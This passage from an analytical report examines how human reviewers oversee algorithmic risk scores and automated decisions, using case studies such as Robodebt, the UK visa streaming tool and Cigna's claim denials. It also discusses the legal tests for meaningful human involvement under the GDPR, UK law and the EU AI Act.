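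The two papers make partly different comparisons. Fogliato and colleagues compare staff who have the tool with the tool alone, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues compare them with staff who don't have it. Staff and tool together could have a smaller gap than either alone. But the findings conflict on whether the gap changed when the tool was introduced. Rittenhouse and colleagues' longer study period may explain this, since Fogliato and colleagues' data end in 2017. Rittenhouse's coauthors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, also disclose that they helped build the tool. It seems fairly safe to conclude that the tool didn't widen the gap, but less safe to say that it narrowed it.

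Rittenhouse and colleagues found most of the improvement among high-risk reports, where investigation was the default and staff had to justify overriding it. That suggests limiting discretion helped. Kentucky also shows how discretion can hurt. In an earlier version of that study, Albright (2023) found that recommending leniency widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because some judges followed the recommendation more than others. According to Fogliato and colleagues' summary, judges in whiter counties complied more, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants.

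Overrides can therefore narrow or widen racial gaps. They can narrow them by correcting a score that gives too much weight to history, as seems to have happened in Allegheny County, or widen them by bringing back differences in treatment that a common rule would have removed. A narrower gap does not prove that decisions improved, since an agency could close it by investigating the wrong families at equal rates across racial groups.

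### Caseworkers discussing a score

Records of decisions don't show what staff thought of a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which teams discussed 207 reports. The teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. In some meetings, chosen at random, the team looked up a score from 1 to 20 after reaching an initial view.

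When the score agreed with the team's view, the team noted this and moved on, and nobody in the transcripts questioned it. Scores in the middle frustrated people. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores useless. Extreme scores got attention, but when they contradicted the team, its members usually argued that the tool was wrong. They said that it gave too much weight to old history or to particular risks such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. One team set aside a score of 19, for instance, because the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns. In four other cases, the reason was that the family was already seeing a social worker or a parent had a referral to a counsellor.

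Only two decisions changed because of a score (one score of 16 and one of 20), both towards more scrutiny. Across all the reports, the researchers found no significant relationship between scores and decisions.

Some of the caseworkers' objections were sound, such as the objection that the model didn't use the new allegation. Others were guesses, and some staff wrongly assumed that the model used parents' criminal records. Because staff looked for flaws only when they disagreed with the score, their explanations are poor evidence that it was wrong. The teams may also have become attached to their initial view, which is the drawback of cognitive forcing. The study covers one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the teams knew that researchers were recording them.

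The finding suggests that showing staff the score will have little effect in a yellow tier, because yellow cases have middling scores by design and staff ignored middling scores. That isn't necessarily a loss, since the fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment also gained almost nothing from exact scores once the machine had taken the cases it was confident about. The algorithm's main job is to pick out the yellow cases, and an agent handling one may learn more from the payment history behind the score than from the score.

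In Douglas County, children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal from home within two years, and even those who scored 20 had only a 35% chance. The chance for a child with a middling score of 12 was therefore some way below 35%, and a caseworker who reads that score as neutral may be mistaking a fairly low risk for even odds. The percentages were on the same screen, but the teams discussed only the score. If managers want yellow scores to influence decisions, they have to tell staff what level of risk justifies action.

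The transcripts also give a reason for caution about automating the outer tiers. Teams raised context that the tool lacked, such as a family's existing social worker, when they disagreed with a high score. If the machine settled every high-scoring case, they would have no chance to raise it.

Studies of other counties have found different patterns. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a western American county whose software could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations, access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk reports but not of higher-risk ones, and its effect shrank over time. In the randomised trial by Baron and colleagues, by contrast, staff responded mainly to the highest scores. Across 121 counties, Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring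 and Welfare State Contact*, estimates that adopting such tools during investigations reduced confirmed maltreatment by only about 1%. These effects are probably small partly because staff decide most cases as they would have without the score.

### How to read an override rate

In Poland, by contrast, job-centre clerks rejected the computer's profile of an unemployed person in fewer than one case in 100, according to early figures in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, even though the profile was meant to be advice. The centres used three profiles from 2014 to 2019. A clerk conducted a computer-based interview, each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, and the total determined the profile and so the kinds of help a person could apply for, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on the internet and human rights. The research institute HIIG reports that the three profiles contained 2%, 65% and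 33% of people.

| Setting | What the system advised | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | One of three profiles | Under 1% |
| Bail judges | Release | 12% |
| Bail judges | Detention | 54% |
| Georgia parole officers, near thresholds | A level of supervision | 26% |
| Allegheny County, highest scores | An investigation | About 23% |

None of these rates is good or bad by itself, because the right rate depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose agents in two offices each override 1% of recommendations, and there are only two options, so overriding a wrong recommendation always corrects it. In the first office, the machine is wrong on 35 of every 100 yellow accounts. At least 34 of those errors get through, so the agents are close to rubber-stamping and need to override more often. In the second office, the machine is wrong on only one account in 200, so at least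 half of the overrides are mistakes and the agents need to override less often.

Even an override rate that equals the machine's error rate is little evidence that agents override the right decisions. Suppose the machine is wrong on ten accounts in 100 and agents override ten. They could correct every error, or they could override ten correct decisions and raise the number of errors to 20.

Clerks in Poland rarely changed the profiles. AlgorithmWatch reports that they mostly lacked time to consider them, and that they feared trouble with their supervisors if a changed decision later turned out badly. HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category. Clerks therefore had good reasons to accept a profile even when they thought it was wrong. This suggests rubber-stamping, although nobody can say how many profiles were wrong without data on outcomes.

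Pressure can also change how often staff override recommendations without improving their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election followed detention recommendations much more often just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual rate soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. A manager who looked only at the override rate might have concluded that the judges had come to trust the tool.

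Staff in Allegheny County departed from the score more often when it was too low, which is better evidence of real judgement than any overall override rate. Other organisations could check for a similar pattern whenever they find a fault in their software, by recalculating the affected scores and counting how many of the wrong ones staff had already overruled. Random audits of overrides would give a less biased answer, because faults don't affect cases at random.

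## Case reports of human review that failed

Inquiries, inspections and lawsuits often show what information staff had, how long they had to decide and what consequences they would have faced for disagreeing with the algorithm. Override counts don't show this, but investigators can question staff and obtain internal documents. Case reports are therefore good evidence of how reviews fail. They can't show how common these failures are, because investigations usually follow complaints and reviews that work well are seldom examined. Court papers need particular care because each side writes them to support its own case.

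The four main cases each concern a different stage of a decision: gathering the facts, passing a case to a reviewer, choosing, and committing to the choice.

### Robodebt and the missing payslips

Australians on unemployment benefit report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office has only the total an employer paid them over a year or a period of employment. If the two records disagree, the person may have under-reported their earnings, or may simply have worked for part of the year. According to the *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (Holmes, 2023), a compliance officer at the welfare agency used to investigate the discrepancy and could require the employer to supply payroll records.

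From 2016 the agency largely replaced this investigation with software. The agency sent recipients a letter about the discrepancy and asked them to confirm or correct the figures online. If they didn't reply, or no longer had payslips from several years earlier, the software spread the income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

An invented case with a simplified benefit rule shows how averaging income could create a false debt. Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and correctly reports no income for the other 13 fortnights, receiving A$500 in each. Averaging turns the A$26,000 of earnings into A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, so the software calculates that the person was due only A$50 a fortnight, and the agency demands A$450 × 13 = A$5,850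 that the person doesn't owe.

The law required the government to prove that a debt existed, but in practice the recipient had to disprove it. The agency went from roughly 20,000 of these cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week, far more than its officers could investigate. Typically, no officer checked the income before a debt notice went out. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the first letters also left out the compliance helpline's number, so people had trouble reaching anyone who could correct the record.

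Adding a reviewer at the end would have achieved little, because the arithmetic was correct but the income was false, and the agency had stopped collecting the payslips that could reveal the error. In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaging alone could not establish a debt. When the court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

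### A flag without a reason

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the Dutch childcare-benefit office used a risk model from 2013 to pick out applications that were likely to contain errors. The model learned from past applications, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand but, according to Amnesty, received no information about why an application had scored highly.

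Suppose one family has a high score because it claims for more hours of childcare than the parents work. Another has a high score because a parent is not Dutch and the family's income is low. An official who knew these reasons would have an idea which document to request from the first family, and would see that there might be nothing wrong with the second family's claim. An official who knows only that the model selected both families has to search both files for a fault. A long search often finds something, such as a missing signature. Until 2019, the authorities and courts applied the rules so strictly that even a small fault could cost a family its entire benefit for the year.

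These officials could spend time on a file and ask parents for more evidence, but they couldn't judge whether the original suspicion was reasonable. Telling them the reasons for the suspicion might not have been enough. The recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one. Still, an official or auditor who sees nationality among the reasons can object to it. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021, partly for using nationality in this model.

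The model was only one cause of the scandal, which harmed tens of thousands of parents. Many came under suspicion because a fraud team was investigating their childminding agency, so a better explanation of the scores would not have helped them.

### Red, amber and green visa applications

In 2015, the UK Home Office introduced a "streaming tool" that rated each visa application red, amber or green for risk. An officer then decided whether to grant the visa, so every application was formally an assisted case. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI) examined the tool's use in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017). Its figures for visit visas at the Croydon office in January and February 2017 show how much depended on the colour. The last column is calculated from the daily targets, assuming a 7.25-hour working day.

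| Rating | Applications | Visas granted | Daily target per officer | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.4% | 75 | About 6 minutes |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.1% | 35 | About 12 minutes |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.6% | 25 | About 17 minutes |

Officers in Istanbul had a daily target of 70 green, 35 amber or 30 red decisions, or 100 in a fourth tier called "Super Green". During a busy period in late 2016, they averaged 137 decisions a day on family visits, or just over three minutes per decision.

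Giving risky applications more time is sensible triage, but the checks on officers' decisions were less sensible. Croydon's five managers would each have had to check about 18 decisions a day to cover the 494 green applications that officers refused and the roughly 3,120 red ones they granted. But no rule required managers to review decisions that matched the rating, such as the roughly 3,300 refusals of red applications, except as part of general quality checks. Refused visitors also had no right to an administrative review, so a mistaken refusal could easily go unnoticed.

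According to the Home Office's response to the inspection, the inspectors recommended that quality checks take account of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Yet ICIBI's later report, *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (2020), found the same imbalance in the review rules. Officers needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one if no check had turned up anything adverse, but not to refuse a red application or grant a green one. By then, officers in Croydon had a target of 22.5 red decisions a day, which gave them a practical reason to agree with the colour.

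Officers could also find it hard to gather more facts. At all four offices the inspectors visited in 2019, staff said they felt forced to decide on the facts they had, and that managers were reluctant to let them postpone a decision for further checks. Officers in such an office would probably not have discovered the yellow account holder's new job.

### Whether the colour changed the decision

Even so, the inspectors found that officers did not refuse red applications automatically. The chief inspector watched one officer grant two linked red applications after examining the evidence. For African visitors in 2019, officers granted 55% of red applications and 99.5% of green ones. In a passage quoted in EIN's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration calls for greater transparency*, the inspectors doubted that officers were assessing all the green applications individually, given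 the daily targets and the near-100% grant rate. Any rubber-stamping may have been most common among green applications, where applicants had no reason to complain because nearly all were approved.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, challenged the tool in court with the help of Foxglove, a legal campaign group. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020) summarises their case. The Home Office was allowed to use nationality to decide how closely to examine an application, but not to decide the outcome. The campaigners argued that a red rating led officers to give more weight to negative evidence, so nationality did affect the outcome. They cited the difference in grant rates between red and green applications as evidence.

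That difference is weak evidence of bias. If the tool was good at picking out applications with poor evidence, officers who never saw the colours would also have refused more of the red ones. The blog also compares 99.5%, the 2019 figure for green African applications, with 48.59%, the 2017 figure for all red applications at Croydon. Proving confirmation bias would require comparing similar applications that were given different colours.

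Staff in Croydon told the 2017 inspectors that someone had temporarily deleted one of the questions in the Home Office's tool, which turned some normally green applications amber. This accidentally created something close to a test of the colour's effect. If officers refused more of these applications than usual, the colour or the extra checks that came with it must have made the difference. The inspectors don't report that anyone made the comparison. But when they disputed decisions in their sample of files, managers seemed to use the rating to justify those decisions. This suggests that the colour had some influence, but doesn't show how much.

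The campaigners also argued that the system created a feedback loop. The Home Office kept a list of nationalities that automatically received a red rating, and a nationality could be added because of a large number of "adverse events", which included refused applications as well as breaches of visa terms. If officers refused more people of one nationality because their applications were red, the refusals helped keep that nationality on the list. Selective labels made the problem harder to detect, because refused applicants never travel and so can't show that they would have gone home on time.

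The Home Office stopped using the tool in August 2020, before any court had ruled on it. EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications* reports that JCWI called this a successful court challenge, while the Home Office said it did not accept the allegations.

### Complexity instead of risk

The first replacement left out both the colours and nationality. As Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, explains, staff checked each form for four favourable facts:

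- recent travel to the UK or Ireland, or residence in certain European countries
- a trip costing no more than 10% of the applicant's annual income
- two years of employment for the applicant or a sponsor
- a planned stay of less than a month

Applications with at least three of these were labelled "non-complex" and went to junior officers. The rest were labelled "complex" and went to more senior ones. The new label is better in one respect, because "complex" describes how much work an application needs, while "high risk" suggests that it should be refused.

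In October 2021, the Home Office reintroduced a list of nationalities whose applications could receive closer examination. A database took over part of the sorting the following month. By the end of 2022, the database contained 41 profiles, covering 21 nationalities, that sent applications to senior officers. Each profile combined nationality with other facts. One covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a particular centre, because about 6% of such applicants had claimed asylum after receiving a visa. The inspectors thought this profile was too broad. They also couldn't see how it would reduce the risk, because it didn't tell officers what to check. Officers in the Dutch case also received flagged applications without being told what to look for.

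Neal's findings were fairly favourable overall. The system appeared to comply with equality law and to identify complex applications accurately, and officers generally decided applications on their merits. But complex applications took longer, 13 profiles had passed their review dates, and the Home Office did too little to monitor whether the sorting worked. Part of the feedback problem also remained, because a high rate of refusals on certain grounds could still put a nationality on the list.

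### Fifty denials in ten seconds

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna reportedly had about a second for each case, compared with minutes for the visa officers. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described the process in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), based on internal documents and interviews with former staff. Cigna had a list of the tests and treatments it would pay for with particular diagnoses. Software checked each claim against the list and, if they didn't match, prepared a denial for a company doctor to sign. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

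Former Cigna employees said the company's doctors saw no patient records and signed denials in batches. One said it took ten seconds to sign 50. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 80 doctors working full-time for the two months.

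Each doctor was a gate in Baum and Laux's terms, because no denial could go out without a doctor's signature. The doctors could presumably have withheld their signatures, but had little information that would give them a reason to. Cigna also sent them monthly scorecards of how many cases they had cleared.

The process makes more sense as a way to save money than as a medical review. The usual way of rejecting a claim, in which a nurse and then a doctor read it, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had simply paid many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a doctor had read every file, the reviews would probably have cost more than they saved.

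The deferral rule would also have kept doctors away from these claims if it had counted only what errors cost Cigna. But patients pay for wrongful denials, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna denied his $350 claim for a blood test that had found a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

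Cigna disputes much of this account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete", that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that reviews take place after treatment, so nobody is denied care. In its formal answer to a class action in California, Cigna (2025) denies that the process is an "algorithm". It replies most fully in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where it says that its doctors approved a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. It also says there that the figure of 1.2 seconds is inaccurate, without giving another, and that denial letters explain the reason and how to appeal.

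Some of this may be right. If the policy plainly excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor can quickly confirm that the codes don't match. But a reviewer who sees only the codes can't discover that one of them is wrong. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) gives an example from another part of Cigna's work, the approval of treatment in advance. Debby Day, one of the company's doctors, noticed that a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the mistake, which prevented a near-certain denial. She said her managers told her to work faster.

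No court has yet decided whether Cigna's doctors reviewed the claims properly. In March 2025 the judge in California dismissed the members' claim for the unpaid benefits, and all the claims of three of the six named plaintiffs. The judge let two claims continue, one that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests and one under the state's unfair competition law. A fourth plaintiff left the case in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) would give the two sides until March 2027 to argue over whether the plaintiffs can represent other members. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

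### Summaries that caseworkers read first

Government departments are again automating fact-gathering, now with language models that summarise evidence for a caseworker. Unlike Robodebt, these tools leave the original documents in the file, where a person can check them. Neither of the two British examples here is known to have failed.

The Home Office tested one tool that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The summaries saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case, but 9% of them were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. That 9% combines missing references, which are a nuisance, with inaccurate accounts of what someone said about their persecution, which could lead to them being refused protection. The Home Office removed the faulty summaries from the pilot,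 so the results provide little evidence of whether a busy caseworker would have noticed them.

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. In October 2026 it published a description of a tool that summarises the evidence in referrals, which are reports it receives about people who may be dangerous. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) examines this description. A referral already has the summary attached when a caseworker first opens it, and each point cites the original document. About 16 caseworkers use the tool for some 1,200 cases a month. They still make every decision, and the DBS requires them to review the source material.

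Illingworth found no published error rate. The DBS tested the tool on invented data, 15 redacted training cases and about 140 real ones. Even if all 140 summaries had been free of serious errors, this would be limited reassurance, because a tool that leaves out something important in 1% of cases has about a one-in-four chance of making no such omission in 140 cases. In normal use, that tool would leave out something important about 12 times a month.

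Omissions are the hardest errors for caseworkers to catch. They can check a false statement by following its citation, but no citation leads them to a missing page. Someone the DBS intends to bar receives the evidence and has eight weeks to respond, so they can point out a mistake. But if a caseworker closes a referral because the summary left out the most serious allegation, nobody is likely to point out the mistake.

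The DBS caseworkers have more time per case than Cigna's doctors did. Each handles about 75 cases a month, which leaves roughly two hours per case, probably enough to read most files. They will lose that time if managers use the summaries to justify giving them more cases.

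## Legal tests of whether a person made the decision

Cigna's doctors signed every denial, so the insurer could name a person who had formally made each decision. Several laws now require meaningful human involvement, not just a signature. This means that someone must have actually considered the case and had the power to change the outcome. The laws differ in what that person has to do and in what happens if nobody does it.

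### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or "similarly significant" effects. Refusing someone a benefit has a legal effect, and the regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant one. As early as 1978, a French law barred courts from judging a person's behaviour solely by automated processing, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026).

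A decision can count as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person signs it. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be more than a token review. An organisation may make decisions covered by Article 22 only if they are necessary for a contract with the person affected, a law authorises them, or that person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person get a human to intervene, put their side and contest the result.

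The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, extended Article 22 to scores in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sends banks estimates of how likely a customer is to repay a loan. When a woman asked for the information behind her score, SCHUFA replied that its clients made the actual decisions. The CJEU (2023) held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the agency would not have to explain the score and the bank generally couldn't. The court left German judges to decide whether a national law provided a valid exception.

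The legal decision can therefore occur during analysis, even if a bank employee makes the final choice. Suppose a German company sends its red accounts to a collection agency without anyone looking at them. The sorting is clearly automated, but its effect may not be significant enough to meet the legal test, because the customer still owes the same amount. The customer would have a stronger case if the transfer added fees or damaged their credit record. Now suppose an employee reviews each transfer and approves 98% of them. By the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score may still count as the decision. If an outside credit agency supplied the score, that agency may also be legally responsible for it.

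The court set no percentage for when a decision draws "strongly" on a score. It relied on the German court's description, in which a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). By that measure, it would be hard to call a red rating from the British visa tool the decision, since officers in Croydon still granted nearly half of the applications rated red.

The refusal rate is also an imperfect measure of the score's influence. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 95 of them without seeing the scores, the scores hardly mattered. If they would have refused only 60, the scores changed the outcome for at least 37 people. A court that sees only the 97 refusals can't tell which is true, so it would need evidence from staff who decided without the score.

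People who want to challenge a score also need to know how it came about. Rijo reports that the same court ruled in February 2025 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that considers these a trade secret must take that claim to a court or regulator rather than refuse to answer.

### Suspending first and reviewing later

Many triage systems freeze an account or a payment first and have a person review it afterwards. A fine against Uber suggests that this can breach Article 22. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824.99 million over automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that no human took part in these decisions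 and that blocked drivers lost income.

Uber disputes part of this. It said in a Reuters story carried by Euronext that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. The authority also found that computers had permanently removed some drivers with low ratings, which Uber denies. Uber has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. If the decision stands, a later review will not excuse an automated suspension that has already cost someone income.

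### Safeguards instead of a prohibition in the UK

The UK has taken a more permissive approach. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant decisions, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and have a person intervene if they ask. Article 22D lets ministers specify in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement.

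An automated decision on a red account, which would need one of three exceptions in Germany, is therefore generally lawful in Britain as long as the company provides the safeguards. A British company that wrongly says its staff decide cases may be hiding a process it could have run legally, and its customers lose the notice and the right to challenge that the safeguards would have given them.

### The regulator's five tests

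The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five things a person should do or have for their involvement to be meaningful. The second column gives examples from cases and experiments already described. Most are not British, but they show what each test might exclude.

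| The person should | An arrangement that would probably fail |
|---|---|
| Review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome | A manager reads a weekly report on accounts already transferred |
| Be able to influence the outcome | An agent has one afternoon to consider vetoing 400 transfers |
| Have the discretion and authority to change it | Polish clerks work under rules that make it hard to change a profile |
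| Have the training to understand the system's logic and limits | Caseworkers wrongly believe that a score uses criminal records |
| Take the relevant data into account | Cigna's doctors reportedly sign denials without seeing patient records |

The person should meet these tests in every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the cases nobody checks have no human involvement. A company that reviews 5% of its red accounts has still automated the other 95%. It should keep reviewing accounts to learn how often the machine is wrong, but the reviews don't change the legal status of the rest. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either, so a manager who sets the threshold has not taken part in each of the decisions that follow.

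The draft distinguishes decisions from simple rules that a person has set in advance. For example, a shop that accepts only certain payment cards has already made its decision, and the software just applies it. On this view, a rule that sends every debt over £500 to an agency might fall outside Articles 22A to 22D, while a rule that sends every account scoring above 75% would fall inside, because the score evaluates the customer. This distinction is awkward because simple rules can also do serious harm, as Robodebt did using plain arithmetic and no prediction.

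The fifth test is also less demanding than it looks, because it concerns the data behind the decision, and reviewers often add most when they know something that isn't in the data. In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, even though the manager doesn't have to ask why the employee was late.

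The guidance is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still refers to its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice, which the guidance will inform (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). It was collecting evidence on AI agents for that code until 20 November (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026).

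### Decision support that decides

Organisations have to classify their own systems before any of these rules can help, and they often overstate the human role when they do. The ICO looked at the hiring tools of more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Many employers called their tools decision support, but the ICO often found no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

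The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an impact assessment from the same month, is more reassuring. It cites a survey in which only 1% of businesses that handle digital personal data reported automated decision-making, and suggests that the figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. Another explanation, suggested by the hiring evidence, is that some employers don't recognise automated decisions as automated. In another survey, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, but this doesn't show whether they checked every decision or changed any.

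Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considered the question in September. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's view that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

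That is a high standard, because Green and Chen's participants changed how they weighed risk after seeing a score and didn't seem to notice. A strict version might require people to form a view before seeing the score. The teams in Douglas County did this, but then made almost no use of the score. Reviewers can be so independent that they ignore good advice. The government had two months to respond to the committee, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

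### Supervising a system under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives people the different role of overseeing high-risk systems, which include those used for credit scoring, recruitment, public benefits and visa applications. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

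These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that the EU agreed in 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

Article 14 mostly describes a supervisor, while the test under Article 22 is whether a person made the decision. This difference is close to Baum and Laux's distinction between corrective and constitutive roles. Suppose a bank's software refuses 1,000 loans a day. An employee who watches the refusal rate and can switch the software off might satisfy Article 14, but no person has decided any of the applications, so the bank still needs an exception under Article 22. If employees instead consider each application properly, Article 22 no longer applies. But they may all fail to notice that the model has started to underrate applicants from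 one region, because each employee sees only a few of them. The bank needs both kinds of involvement, and complying with one article is poor evidence that it complies with the other.

Article 14 also has a weakness Bainbridge would have recognised. It requires developers to enable overseers to notice faults and resist automation bias, but sets no measure of whether overseers do so.

### Machines that may approve but not refuse

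American rules on medical coverage take a third approach, which depends on the outcome. A California law in force since January 2025 bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified professional may make those decisions, after considering the patient's medical history and circumstances. The law does not ban automated approvals, so an insurer can let software approve the easy requests and send the rest to doctors.

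The usual justification is that wrongful refusals harm the individual. If software wrongly approves a scan, the insurer loses money, but if it wrongly refuses one, the patient pays or goes without. The arrangement can also give doctors more time for difficult requests. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests and its doctors have 100 hours, or six minutes for each. If software approves 800, the doctors have half an hour for each remaining request, as long as the insurer doesn't cut their hours.

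A real review also makes refusals more expensive, so an insurer that had to pay for a review each time it refused a claim would probably approve many small claims, as Cigna once did. This would be good for patients, though everyone's premiums would have to cover the unnecessary tests.

The justification fails where a lenient decision can harm someone, as with a mistaken all-clear after a mammogram or a child-abuse report closed too soon. Automatically approving an unnecessary operation could also injure the patient. A better rule would let machines make the decisions whose errors would harm the organisation rather than the individual, which in insurance are usually approvals.

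Even when a person must make every refusal, software can bias that person's decision. Doctors who know that software approves the easy requests may treat the remaining ones as suspect. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians similarly undertreated patients after learning that an AI had declined to decide.

### Automated refusals in South Africa

South Africa let software refuse very large numbers of people a monthly grant, which was introduced in 2020 for people with no income and is now worth 370 rand (about $23). Regulations passed in April 2022 made applications online-only and in many cases made the results of automated checks final, according to the legal scholar Mark Gaffley in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The checks compared applicants' details with government databases and looked for money arriving in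 their bank accounts.

Any deposit could count as income, including a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government had estimated the target group at about 18.3 million people. The automated checks may not explain the whole fall, because the move to online-only applications would also have excluded people.

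A think tank and a campaign group went to court in 2023. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for August 2026.

The challenge relied on the right to social assistance and the fairness of the process, not on a definition of human involvement like the one in Article 22. Those grounds cover a problem that a test of human involvement can miss, because an official who looked at each file and saw a deposit might also have refused the grant. Someone needed to ask the applicant where the money came from, and appeals were also online-only.

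### Whether people can do what the law asks

Ben Green, who ran the experiments on bail and loans with Chen, reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued in 2022 that laws of this kind rest on a mistake. In Crick's summary, Green concluded that such policies often assume abilities people don't reliably have, and that they can give false reassurance about flawed systems. An agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, then blame that official when something goes wrong.

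Green proposes moving the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. Under this rule, the Polish job centres would have had to show in advance that clerks had the time and freedom to correct a wrong profile.

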